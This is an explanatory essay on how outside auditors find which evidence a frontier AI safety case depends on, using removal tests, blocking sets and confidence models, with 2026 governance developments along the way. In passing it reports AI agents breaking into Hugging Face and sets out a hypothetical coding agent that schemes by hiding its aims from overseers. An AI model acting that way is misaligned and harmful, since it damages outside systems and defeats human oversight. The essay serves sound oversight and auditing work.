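# Identifying which evidence a safety case depends on for third-party audit

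## Safety cases and what an outside reviewer has to check

A safety case is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, together with the evidence behind it. A company that wants to release an AI model might write one to explain why the model will not help criminals break into computer networks, citing test results, expert opinions and records of how its staff ran the tests. An outside reviewer can rarely check all of this material, so they have to work out which evidence the conclusion depends on and spend the available time on that.

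Other industries used safety cases before AI developers did. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to assure safety by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety case as the alternative that grew out of this criticism. Firms in defence, aerospace and self-driving cars have since adopted it. More recently, researchers, governments and AI developers have started to work out what a safety case would look like for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day.

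The developer usually writes the safety case before a large decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer examines it, and then a board of directors or a regulator decides. The developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable, and until then the system is assumed to be unsafe. Showing that the engineers used the best testing methods available, or that the design meets a standard, is not enough unless the developer also explains why those facts mean the risk is acceptable.

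Critics argue, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, that safety cases give false comfort because an adequate one is very hard to write and very hard to review. There is little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners think well of the method. For an audit, the difficulty of reviewing is the more serious problem, because a long case with a tidy diagram and thousands of log files can exhaust a reviewer before she finds the one file that matters.

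### Claims, argument steps, assumptions and evidence

The top claim of a safety case is the safety conclusion that the developer wants the whole case to establish. It can be numerical. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million a year. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, prefer a claim in words, that there is "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think nobody can yet evaluate frontier AI reliably against a number. With that wording, however, a reviewer and a developer can disagree about what "unacceptable" means before either has looked at a test result.

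Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower ones. Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on two kinds of argument step. Decomposition splits a claim about the whole into claims about its parts. For example, the developer might argue that cyber risk is acceptable if the risk from each main way of doing harm is acceptable. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. The developer might argue that the model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities if it fails a set of exercises in finding them. Each step depends on an assumption, in these examples that the list of harms is complete and that the exercises resemble real attacks. Their diagrams show these assumptions as side-claims next to the steps that need them, so a reader can see them and ask for evidence.

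Their template for a cyber case has several steps between the top claim and a test. The developer first chooses risk models, each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and so performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer picks the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model which cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere. The developer then chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real skill, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Only the claim at the bottom is narrow enough for a test to settle, for instance that the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on a particular set of tasks.

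Some branches of the argument do not end in a test. For attacks of a kind nobody has seen before, Goemans and colleagues rely instead on evidence that the developer will watch for them after release and revise the case if they appear. An item of evidence is one result, document or observation that the developer cites for a claim, so it can be a benchmark score, a policy document, a mathematical proof or an expert's opinion. Most items summarise records, meaning transcripts, logs, survey answers or version files. A reviewer who has read only a test report has not yet seen the records behind it.

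Two notations are common for diagramming a safety case. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) uses the three components in its name, and Goemans and colleagues chose it because newcomers find it easier to read. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six building blocks (goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications) and two kinds of connector. GSN's goals, strategies and solutions roughly correspond to CAE's claims, arguments and evidence, and its remaining blocks give assumptions and background conditions a fixed place. In either notation, a reader can trace a path from any item up to the top claim. But when two items support one claim, plain lines don't show whether the claim needs both or whether either is enough. A reviewer needs to know this and may have to ask.

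A careful developer also writes down how the case could fail. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or the step between them. One example is "The model failed the exercises because the testers prompted it badly." The test result may be genuine, but the model may still have the skill. Goemans and colleagues want developers to disclose defeaters, because they show where the case needs more support. They are just as useful to a reviewer, who gets a list of points to challenge.

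### A small invented case

In an invented example, a developer wants to release a model to the public. The top claim of its safety case is that the model gives unskilled users no serious help with cyberattacks, and the developer cites four items of evidence.

| Item | What it is | What it is there to show | Records behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | An automated task suite | The model lacks the skill | Transcripts and scores |
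| E2 | An expert-run trial | The model lacks the skill | Session logs and scores |
| E3 | A version record | The tested version is the released one | Version files |
| E4 | A record of how testers worked with the model | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Prompts, tools and settings |

E1 and E2 do the same job, and either is enough to show that the model lacks the skill. E3 and E4 each answer a defeater. Perhaps the testers examined a different version from the one the public will get; perhaps they coaxed a poor performance out of a capable model. Nothing else in the case answers those two doubts. So the top claim needs:

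(E1 or E2) and E3 and E4

The same automated grader scored both E1 and E2, which a diagram of the case could easily leave out. The grader is a program that reads the model's attempts and marks each as a success or a failure.

### Three questions for the reviewer

An outside reviewer has to check whether the safety case's argument follows, whether its conclusion depends on a given piece of evidence, and whether that evidence is what the developer says it is. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the next.

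To check the reasoning, the reviewer assumes that every item is true and asks whether the top claim follows. If the developer had left out E3, the claim would not follow, however thorough the tests, because nobody could tell whether the results applied to the released model. It would also not follow if the task suite contained only attacks on websites and the attackers the developer worries about mostly write malicious software. A reviewer can find faults of this kind using only the safety case and some knowledge of the field.

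A safety case depends on an item of evidence if losing that item would leave the top claim unsupported. Here, the case depends on both E3 and E4. It doesn't depend on E1 alone, because E2 would still show that the model lacks the skill, and it could likewise lose E2 if E1 remained. How impressive an item looks doesn't affect whether the case depends on it. E1 might run to thousands of transcripts and fill most of the developer's report, while E3 might be one line in a log.

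A reviewer uses the records to check whether an item of evidence is what the developer says it is. This includes checking whether the transcripts match the scores in the report, whether the released file is identical to the one the testers used, and whether the testers gave the model the tools a determined user would give it or stopped after one prompt. A safety case can depend on an item that is false. An item can also be genuine but irrelevant to the case, and a reviewer who spends a week confirming it learns very little about whether the model is safe.

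This last kind of checking takes more time and more access to the developer's systems and staff, and outside reviewers are short of both. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had six days on site. A reviewer therefore has to choose what to check this way, and can decide by asking which evidence the safety case depends on.

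A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of evidence to check matters. Suppose each of the four items has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the reviewer has time to check two. Before she starts, the chance that the evidence supports the top claim is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 80%. (The 0.99 is the chance that at least one of E1 and E2 is right, which is enough for that part of the argument.) Finding E1 and E2 sound raises the overall chance to 81%, while finding E3 and E4 sound raises it to 99%.

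The 99% is too high because E1 and E2 share a grader and could well be wrong together. A faulty grader would invalidate both, so the grader belongs on her list with E3 and E4. The method also works only if she has read the argument correctly. If the experts in E2 tried just a handful of tasks, E2 may not be enough by itself, in which case the argument depended on E1 from the start and she has skipped it. This is a reason to settle whether the argument follows before deciding which records to open.

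### Who asks for outside review

Demand for this kind of checking grew quickly in the second half of 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. Some of this checking is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, in which, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Both had also promised that month to embed outside evaluators within their organisations. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine the material and report their conclusions.

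In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. On November 16 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls them credible partners but argues that the arrangement does not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12.

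Governments want outside review as well. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement in favour of independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and a bill before the US Congress, the Frontier Act, would put testing requirements into federal law. Illinois and California have passed audit laws. The two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9 mostly concern who may audit. Under AB 1405, auditors who check compliance with state law will have to register, may not evaluate their own earlier work, and must keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to be audited, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's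 *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, told a state agency to consult national experts on whether to place verifiers inside the large AI companies and whether to have outsiders verify the risk assessments those companies must file. Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The agency recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them itself, so that companies no longer pick their own auditors. The worry is that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, as METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing, quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

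The agency proposes dividing responsibility for deciding what makes an audit adequate. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set mandatory standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed verifiers would turn those standards into test procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. The scheme won't be binding until the legislature acts, and legislators can propose new bills from December 7. If they adopt it, the verifiers who write the procedures will probably make much of the decision about which records to open and in what order.

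## Testing a conclusion by taking evidence away

A reviewer can test whether a safety case depends on an item of evidence by removing the item and judging whether the rest of the case still supports the top claim. The answer changes with how much support the claim needs, what counts as removing the item, and who does the judging.

### What a conclusion depends on

An item is necessary if the top claim loses its support without it. In the invented case, the version record (E3) is necessary. An item is sufficient for a claim if it supports that claim by itself. The task suite (E1) is sufficient for the claim that the model lacks the skill, though no single item is sufficient for the top claim. An item is merely contributing if it adds support that the claim could do without. E1 is merely contributing while the expert-run trial (E2) is in place, because it makes a reader surer that the model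 lacks the skill, but E2 alone would be enough to support that claim.

A piece of evidence or an assumption is "load-bearing" if it is necessary for the top claim. The label applies only to one version of one safety case, because an item that is load-bearing now may no longer be necessary after the developer runs a third test.

Whether evidence is load-bearing is a separate question from whether it is strong. An item is strong if it gives good reason to believe the claim it backs. In the invented case, E2 might be the strongest item, with experts working through hundreds of sessions, but the case could still stand without it because E1 serves the same purpose. The record of how testers worked with the model (E4) might be weak, perhaps a page of notes typed up afterwards, yet the whole case would still depend on it. Reviewers should worry most about items like E4. A reviewer who challenges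 every weak item may spend days discrediting evidence that the case doesn't need.

Relevance is no better than prominence as a guide to which evidence a safety case depends on. Many items in a long case are relevant to the top claim, but removing any one of them would usually leave that claim supported.

The evidence that makes a reader confident can also differ from the evidence the written argument depends on. Suppose a board member approves the release mainly because she knows and trusts the experts who ran E2. Without E2 she would vote no, although E1 would still support the argument. It is more dangerous when the argument depends on evidence the board overlooks. E3 is a dull version record in an appendix, so removing it could leave every board member just as confident, even though the argument would fail. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether she is testing the document, by asking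 whether the claim follows from the remaining evidence, or the board, by asking what would change its mind. When the two tests give different answers, either the document omits a reason that the board finds persuasive or the board hasn't followed the argument.

### The removal test

The test for the document has six steps:

1. Fix the exact wording of the top claim and how much support counts as enough.
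2. List the items of evidence, along with any assumptions that the argument needs and the developer hasn't stated.
3. Take one entry off the list and leave everything else alone.
4. Trace the claims that the entry touched, from the one it supported directly up to the top.
5. Judge again whether the top claim has enough support.
6. Put the entry back and repeat with the next one.

The reviewer sets the threshold before removing any evidence because the results depend on it. If one sound test of the model's skill is enough, the conclusion in the invented case can stand without E1. If the developer's policy requires two kinds of test to agree, the conclusion needs both E1 and E2, though the evidence is the same. A reviewer who set the threshold after seeing the results could choose it to get either answer. She also puts each entry back before removing the next, so that she can tell which removal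 weakened the conclusion.

Tracing which claims are affected is the laborious step, and Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* sets out rules for it. The paper was written for engineers who had to keep old safety cases up to date, but they had the same problem as an auditor, who needs to know what else is affected when part of the case no longer holds. In a Goal Structuring Notation diagram, the engineer puts a cross over the challenged element and follows the lines. A challenge to an item of evidence passes to every claim that relies on it, and then to the claims above those. A challenge to background information spreads further, because claims lower down inherit that information. If a case assumes that an aircraft flies within certain limits and the airline exceeds them, every claim made under that assumption comes into question.

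In one of their examples, operating experience casts doubt on a study of how components fail. That undermines a claim about the components' reliability, then an estimate of how often the system will fail, and finally the claim that the system is acceptably safe. No other evidence supports any step in the chain, so the top claim loses its support.

The rules identify only potential damage, so an engineer has to decide at each point whether it is real. Kelly and McDermid illustrate this with a nuclear reactor's trip system, which must respond within five seconds. An analysis of the software puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The crosses run up the diagram to the five-second claim, but an engineer can reasonably stop there, because the test results still support the claim and are well within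 the limit. The remaining argument is weaker, and the engineer may want to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. In the terms used above, the analysis was contributing evidence.

They also advise engineers to write down their reason whenever they decide that a loss has no further effect. An auditor should do the same, because mistakes in these decisions are easy to miss and a written reason gives a second person something to check.

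If one sound test of skill is enough, the top claim in the invented case still holds if either E1 or E2 alone is removed, since each can stand in for the other. It fails if E3 or E4 is removed. So E3 and E4 are load-bearing, and E1 and E2 are not. Because this test removes one item at a time, it doesn't show whether the developer could drop E1 and E2 together.

The list in step 2 should also include the assumption that the test tasks resemble the attacks unskilled users would attempt. Without it, neither E1 nor E2 is much evidence about real attacks, so the case depends on this assumption too, although it isn't in the developer's table of evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know that one grader scored both tests won't list the grader, and so won't discover that the case depends on it. The test can find dependence only on things that someone has listed. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge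 the same limit in their own method. Their diagrams don't record when one item of evidence feeds into another, so engineers have to work out those links before they start drawing crosses.

### Missing, unreliable or contrary

The reviewer can take E2 away in three ways. She can treat it as missing, as though the experts had never run their trial. She can treat it as unreliable, meaning that the trial took place but she can't trust the result, perhaps because the session logs don't match the scores. Or she can suppose that it showed the opposite, with the experts getting the model to carry out serious attacks. In the invented case, these three ways lead to different answers.

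| Item | If missing | If unreliable | If it showed the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, task suite | Top claim stands | Stands if the fault affects only E1 | Fails: the model has the skill |
| E2, expert trial | Top claim stands | Stands if the fault affects only E2 | Fails: the model has the skill |
| E3, version record | Fails | Fails | Fails: testers examined another model |
| E4, record of testers' methods | Fails | Fails | Fails: testers held the model back |

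The last column differs for E1 and E2 because demonstrating a skill is stronger evidence than failing to find it. If experts watched the model break into a realistic system, a low score on an automated suite would not outweigh what they saw. The formula "E1 or E2" describes what happens when one test is absent, and applying it to two tests that disagree would give the wrong answer. The safety case still holds without E2's favorable result, but it would fail if the same trial had produced an unfavorable one.

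When an item is unreliable, the cause of the fault affects which other items the reviewer should doubt. If a tester mistyped a few scores in E2, the reviewer can treat the trial as missing without doubting the other evidence. If the grader scored the sessions incorrectly, it may have scored the transcripts in E1 incorrectly too. If a member of staff altered the logs, the reviewer has to question everything else that person supplied, which could include E3 and E4.

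The top claim fails in all three columns for E3, but the developer's next step differs. If the record is missing, somebody may only need to find it, but if it shows that the testers examined an earlier version, the developer has to run the tests again.

The first meaning applies when the developer refuses to hand over an item, because the reviewer then wants to know whether the case stands without it. The other two matter more when she is choosing which records to open, because she would discover a faulty or contrary result by opening them. If she tries only the first meaning, she will put E1 and E2 at the bottom of her list, which is right only if she has no particular reason to suspect that the true results were bad.

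Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes a method for choosing between rival explanations. In one step, the analyst considers how much her conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if those items were wrong, misleading or open to another interpretation. The last possibility is a useful addition to the table, because an item can be genuine and accurate but misinterpreted. Suppose the model scored badly on E1 because it refused most of the tasks. The transcripts match the scores and the grader worked correctly, but the refusals show that the model was unwilling to do the tasks, not that it was unable, and a persistent user might persuade it to do them.

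### Following a rule or asking a person

Step 5 of the test requires a judgement, which a reviewer might prefer to replace with a rule. A rule gives everyone the same answer, and software can apply it to a case with hundreds of claims.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used a rule of this kind in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building and evaluating safety cases, to an argument that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks. In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater (a doubt about a claim) leaves that claim unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top one. Someone must show that the doubt is mistaken, or the developer must change the case or the system, or openly accept any remaining doubt as a residual risk.

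A strict rule suits a company deciding whether it has finished its work, but it doesn't help a reviewer find the evidence a case depends on, because it treats almost every item as essential. In the invented case, an unresolved doubt about E1 would make the top claim fail even though E2 is unaffected. The formulas that Barrett and colleagues use to calculate numerical confidence have the same drawback, as they acknowledge. The formulas treat every sub-claim as necessary, even when either of two would be enough. Assurance 2.0 allows an assessor to adjust the results by hand, but Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments "ad-hoc and subjective" and want assessors to limit or justify them, since two assessors who adjust differently will reach different answers.

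A better rule for the invented case is to write the evidence the conclusion needs as (E1 or E2) and E3 and E4, then delete one term at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds. This still relies on judgement, because someone must first decide whether the task suite is thorough enough for E1 alone to stand in for E2. Probably the best reason to write the formula down is that other people can then see that judgement and argue with it.

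The alternative is to give the reduced case to a reviewer and ask whether the top claim still follows. The reviewer may notice dependencies that aren't in a diagram. For example, the experts in E2 may have tried only the tasks marked as borderline in E1, in which case E2 makes little sense without E1 and can't replace it. But another reviewer may disagree, and each reviewer has to reread the case from scratch for every item removed.

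Kelly and McDermid used software to trace the links in the argument and flag every claim that losing a piece of evidence might affect. In their experience, a person can do this tracing by hand only in trivially simple examples. The software flags too many claims rather than too few, and an engineer decides which flags to pursue. This seems a fair division of labour for an audit, because software is less likely to miss a branch of the argument and a person is better at judging whether that branch still holds.

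### When the judge has already seen the item

When a reviewer who has read E2 tries to imagine the case without it, she still knows that a team of experts failed to get anything dangerous out of the model. This may make E1 look more convincing than it would have looked alone. She then reports that the case doesn't need E2, when her confidence in E1 partly comes from it. If she found serious flaws in E2, she may instead rate E1 lower than it deserves.

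The most direct remedy is to ask people who have never seen the item. One group reads the full case, and another reads a version from which an editor has removed E2 and every mention of it. If both groups accept the top claim, the case probably doesn't need E2. Testing four items this way takes five groups, and testing 100 would take 101, each with access to a developer's confidential material. A reviewer could reasonably save this method for one or two items whose role is in dispute.

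An easier remedy is to control the order of reading. The reviewer opens E1 first, writes down whether it would be enough alone, and only then opens E2. This needs no extra resources, but she has to plan it before she starts, and it won't work if the developer's summary reveals all the results on page one.

She and the other reviewers can also rank the items blind, each ordering them by how much the top claim depends on them, without seeing the developer's ranking or each other's. They will still remember E2, so blind ranking doesn't solve the original problem, but it does stop them from copying an answer. If one reviewer ranks E4 first and another ranks it last, E4's role in the argument isn't clear, and they can go back to the text to settle it.

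Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, include blind ranking in a set of tests for the person who has to approve a system. They worry that a company in a hurry can now use AI tools to help write a fluent safety case that its own decision-makers don't understand. In their worked example, a fictional firm called RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. They consider the danger that the agent might scheme, meaning pursue its own aims while hiding them from its overseers.

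In the ranking test, the decision-maker ranks four features of the RobotCorp system by how much confidence in the top claim depends on each: how well the software oversight works, whether the physical safeguards work independently, what the agent has permission to do, and how much work its human overseers can handle. She justifies her top three, and a domain expert marks the answer. To pass, she must either match the safety case's own sensitivity analysis or defend the difference. The second option matters because whoever wrote the case may have misjudged what it depends on.

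In another test, the decision-maker has to suppose that the figures for how well the oversight works are unreliable. She names the claims she would be less confident in, puts them in order, describes the smallest change that would restore support, and says whether the company could afford it. In a similar exercise, an expert picks the change, and she records a timestamped prediction before hearing the answer. This is a removal test in which evidence is treated as unreliable rather than absent, but its purpose is to find out whether a person understands the case.

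Barrett and colleagues also ask her which claims she could remove without changing her decision, and what evidence would reverse her recommendation in either direction. These questions are about her confidence, and her answers may not match what the document depends on. The check on her first answer is weak because the project group marks it by consensus, and the members could all misread their own case in the same way.

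She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand. For each entry she records how well she understands it and, separately, whether her decision depends on understanding it. In a register for RobotCorp, one team member recorded that the decision depended on the claimed performance figures for the oversight controls, but that they understood only the role those figures played. An entry like that is a good place for an outside reviewer to start. Another team member knew little about the AI model's internal design but judged that only the model's results mattered to the decision.

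Nobody has yet taken these tests, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish a decision-maker who understands a safety case from one who only talks well about it. Outside reviewers could still use the ranking and the failed measurement as interview questions. If the developer's own staff can't say what would follow from losing E4, the reviewer has learned something about the case before reading any logs.

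### Dropping a small share of the data

Auditors can apply the same idea within a single item of evidence. A test report reduces thousands of records to one result, which may depend on very few of them.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) presents a way to check whether dropping a tiny share of an economics study's data could overturn its conclusion. Testing every combination would take too long. There are more than a billion ways to drop four of 400 data points, so an analysis that takes one second would need over 33 years to cover them all. Instead, the method calculates how far the result would move if each data point counted for slightly less. It then drops the points with the largest effect in the chosen direction and reruns the analysis without them. If the conclusion changes, the rerun confirms that it depended on those points, but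 if it doesn't, dropping a different group might still have changed it.

Broderick and colleagues give the example of a trial in Mexico that gave some communities better access to small loans and measured household business profits. The trial covered about 16,500 households, and the estimated effect on profit was slightly negative, at −4.5. When they dropped a single household, the estimate became +0.4. The original estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the change of sign didn't overturn a firm finding. But when they dropped 15 households, the trial appeared to show a statistically significant benefit.

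Other results held up much better. In a study of cash payments to poor Mexican families, Broderick and colleagues had to drop nearly 7% of the observations from one period before the estimated benefit for those families changed sign. They attribute the difference between fragile and sturdy results to the size of the effect compared with the noise in the data. A larger sample doesn't remove the fragility, and the usual margins of error don't reveal it. They advise researchers to keep fragile results but be more careful about applying them to other populations. A reviewer should take the same care when a developer uses a narrow test result to predict what the public will do with a model.

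*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to AI evaluation, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Removing just two of 57,477 historical votes changed which model ranked first. In those two votes, the second-ranked model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. In MT-bench, a much smaller collection, the top model changed only after 92 of the 3,355 human votes were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions.

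A reviewer can use the method on a safety claim as well as a leaderboard ranking, because it identifies the records a result depends on. Suppose E1's score falls just under the level at which the developer would have to worry. The reviewer can work out how few successes wrongly marked as failures would push it over, and start by checking the transcripts that came closest to success. If the score is far below that level, a few marking errors won't matter, but a grader that misses most successes still would.

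## When several items support the same claim

In the invented case, the removal test makes the task suite (E1) and the expert-run trial (E2) each look dispensable, because the reviewer removes one while the other is still in place. If she stopped there, she might report that the developer could do without both, but nothing else in the case shows that the model lacks the skill.

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Suppose an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. Under the "but-for" test that lawyers use, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. By this test, neither the match nor the lightning caused the fire, because either one would have started it without the other.

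Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by allowing an effect to depend on its cause under a contingency. In their example, two fires are advancing on a house, and its destruction depends on fire A under the contingency that nobody started fire B. A reviewer can do the same by removing E2 and then, with E2 still out, removing E1. This time the top claim falls.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restricts the contingencies to facts that actually held. In the forest fire, the modified definition names the match and the lightning together as the cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gets the same result, since neither passes the test alone but the pair does. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that naming the pair arguably reverses the logic. It proposes an account that names one or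 the other when either is enough to start the fire, and the pair only when the fire needs both.

The evidence that is enough to support a conclusion is different from the evidence that would have to be undermined to defeat it, and a reviewer can use knowledge of both. Similarly, if a lit match and a lightning strike were each enough to burn down a forest, someone who wanted to save it would have had to stop both.

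### Sufficient sets and blocking sets

A sufficient set is a group of items that supports the top claim without the rest. A blocking set is a group whose joint loss leaves the top claim unsupported. Both must be minimal, meaning that every item in the group is needed, but two blocking sets can still differ in size. Halpern also requires causes to be minimal, because otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

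The sufficient sets come from multiplying out the formula for the invented case. (E1 or E2) and E3 and E4 becomes:

(E1 and E3 and E4) or (E2 and E3 and E4)

So the sufficient sets are {E1, E3, E4} and {E2, E3, E4}. All four items together also support the top claim, but they aren't a sufficient set because the other three would still support it if either E1 or E2 were removed.

To find the blocking sets, the reviewer asks how the formula could fail. It fails if the version record (E3) is missing, if the record of how testers worked with the model (E4) is missing, or if E1 and E2 are both missing. The blocking sets are {E3}, {E4} and {E1, E2}. A load-bearing item is a blocking set on its own and belongs to every sufficient set. Removing one item at a time finds the load-bearing items but misses every larger blocking set, such as {E1, E2}.

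Every blocking set shares at least one item with every sufficient set. If one didn't, losing it would leave some sufficient set intact, and the top claim would still be supported. The reviewer can therefore also find the blocking sets by picking one item from each sufficient set, here {E1, E3, E4} and {E2, E3, E4}. Picking E3 both times gives {E3}, picking E4 both times gives {E4}, and picking E1 and then E2 gives {E1, E2}. Any other choice includes an unnecessary item, such as E1 in {E1, E3}.

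A hitting set is a group that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter used hitting sets in the 1980s to diagnose faulty equipment. Observations of a broken device reveal groups of parts that can't all be working, so a diagnosis must include at least one part from each group. Safety engineers use a similar idea in fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could produce it. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident, but wouldn't be if any one of them were removed. If we treat the top claim losing its support as the accident, the minimal cut sets are the blocking sets.

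A reviewer has to judge how the evidence fits together, whereas an engineer can usually look up how the parts of a machine connect. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models of the same event can give different causes, and they think this is useful because people can then argue about which model is better. Reviewers can argue about the formula in the same way. If the experts in E2 tried too few tasks for E2 to support the claim alone, the case needs E1, and {E1} becomes a blocking set.

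### Finding the sets in a larger case

Each item can be present or absent, so a case with n items has 2 to the power n possible combinations. The invented case has 16, and only three of them support the top claim. With 20 items there are more than a million. A reviewer who spent an hour on each, working around the clock, would need about 120 years to check them all.

She can avoid most of this work. If she has written the formula down, software can derive the sets from it. If she is judging by hand, she can skip any combination whose result she can already infer. For example, if she knows the claim fails without E3, she doesn't have to test the loss of E3 along with anything else. She can also skip any group that contains a smaller group she knows is enough, provided that none of the extra items counts against the claim. In the invented case, after testing the loss of each item separately,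 she only has to test the loss of E1 and E2 together.

She could also check only single items and pairs. A case with 100 items has 4,950 pairs, but she can skip those whose items support separate claims, since each claim keeps its other support after the loss. She would miss a blocking set of three, which might be acceptable if three independent failures are unlikely.

If the auditor needs only one sufficient set, she can find it with one judgement per item. She removes each item in turn, leaves it out if the top claim still stands, and puts it back if not. If she starts with E1, she can leave it out but has to restore E2, E3 and E4, so the set is {E2, E3, E4}. If she starts with E2 instead, she gets {E1, E3, E4}. She should start with the items that would take longest to check, so that she drops the ones she can spare and probably ends up with a set she has time to verify.

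Listing every set can still be impractical. Suppose a case has ten necessary claims, each backed by two interchangeable tests. There are two choices of test for each claim, so the case has 1,024 sufficient sets. It has only ten blocking sets, one for each pair of tests, so listing those is much more useful.

### Confirming the support and overturning it

To confirm that the evidence supports the top claim, the reviewer has to verify every item in one sufficient set, such as E2, E3 and E4. Verifying E1, E2 and E3 is not enough, even though it also covers three items, because E4 could still be false.

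To overturn the support, the auditor has to show that every item in one blocking set fails. A wrong version record is enough by itself, but a serious flaw in E1 is enough only if E2 fails as well. E1 and E2 might fail together, since the same grader scored both.

It makes sense to check E3 and E4 first, because if either fails, the remaining evidence can't support the claim. If both are sound, she can check E2's hundreds of sessions before E1's thousands of transcripts, and examine E1 in full only if E2 fails. She should still look through E1 for signs that the model succeeded at something dangerous, because that could defeat the claim even if E2, E3 and E4 are all sound.

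If E1 turns out to be worthless and E2 is sound, the top claim is still supported, but it now depends on E2. The reviewer should report that change even though the conclusion is the same. Overturning the support would show that the developer hasn't shown the model to be safe, but it wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous.

### Alternative and complementary support

Identifying which evidence a safety case depends on requires knowing whether two items can substitute for each other. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that Goal Structuring Notation leaves experts to judge whether a claim needs all of its supports or only one.

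Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, distinguish alternative support from complementary support. Support is alternative when each item backs the whole claim independently. Their example is the claim that a system is fit for use, backed by conclusive tests and by formal verification, a mathematical check of the design. If b and c are the confidence placed in the two items, and each item would fully establish the claim if it were sound, confidence in the claim is:

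b + c − bc

With b at 0.5 and c at 0.75, confidence in the claim is 0.875. Losing b reduces it to 0.75, and losing c reduces it to 0.5, so some confidence remains either way.

Support is complementary when each item covers only part of the claim. A developer who argues that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard needs evidence for each hazard, and good evidence about fire doesn't make up for missing evidence about flooding. Guiochet and colleagues let an assessor give the parts different weights, so that losing the evidence on a minor hazard reduces confidence less than losing the evidence on a severe one. At full weight, losing any part reduces confidence to zero.

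A weighted average of confidence can hide missing evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30% and everything else for 10%. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the evidence on each, the weighted average is 90.5%. If the evidence on the 30% hazard disappeared, the average would still be 62%, although nobody would have shown that the system was safe from that hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by requiring every part of the argument to be sound before anyone calculates a number.

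In the invented case, E1 and E2 are alternatives as long as each covers the whole skill, and each needs E3 and E4 as complements. If the task suite contained only attacks on websites and the experts tried only to get the model to write malicious software, each would cover half of the skill. The formula would then become E1 and E2 and E3 and E4, and every item would be load-bearing. The reviewer has to read what each test covered, because two favourable results can share the heading "The model lacks the skill" even if neither test covered the whole skill.

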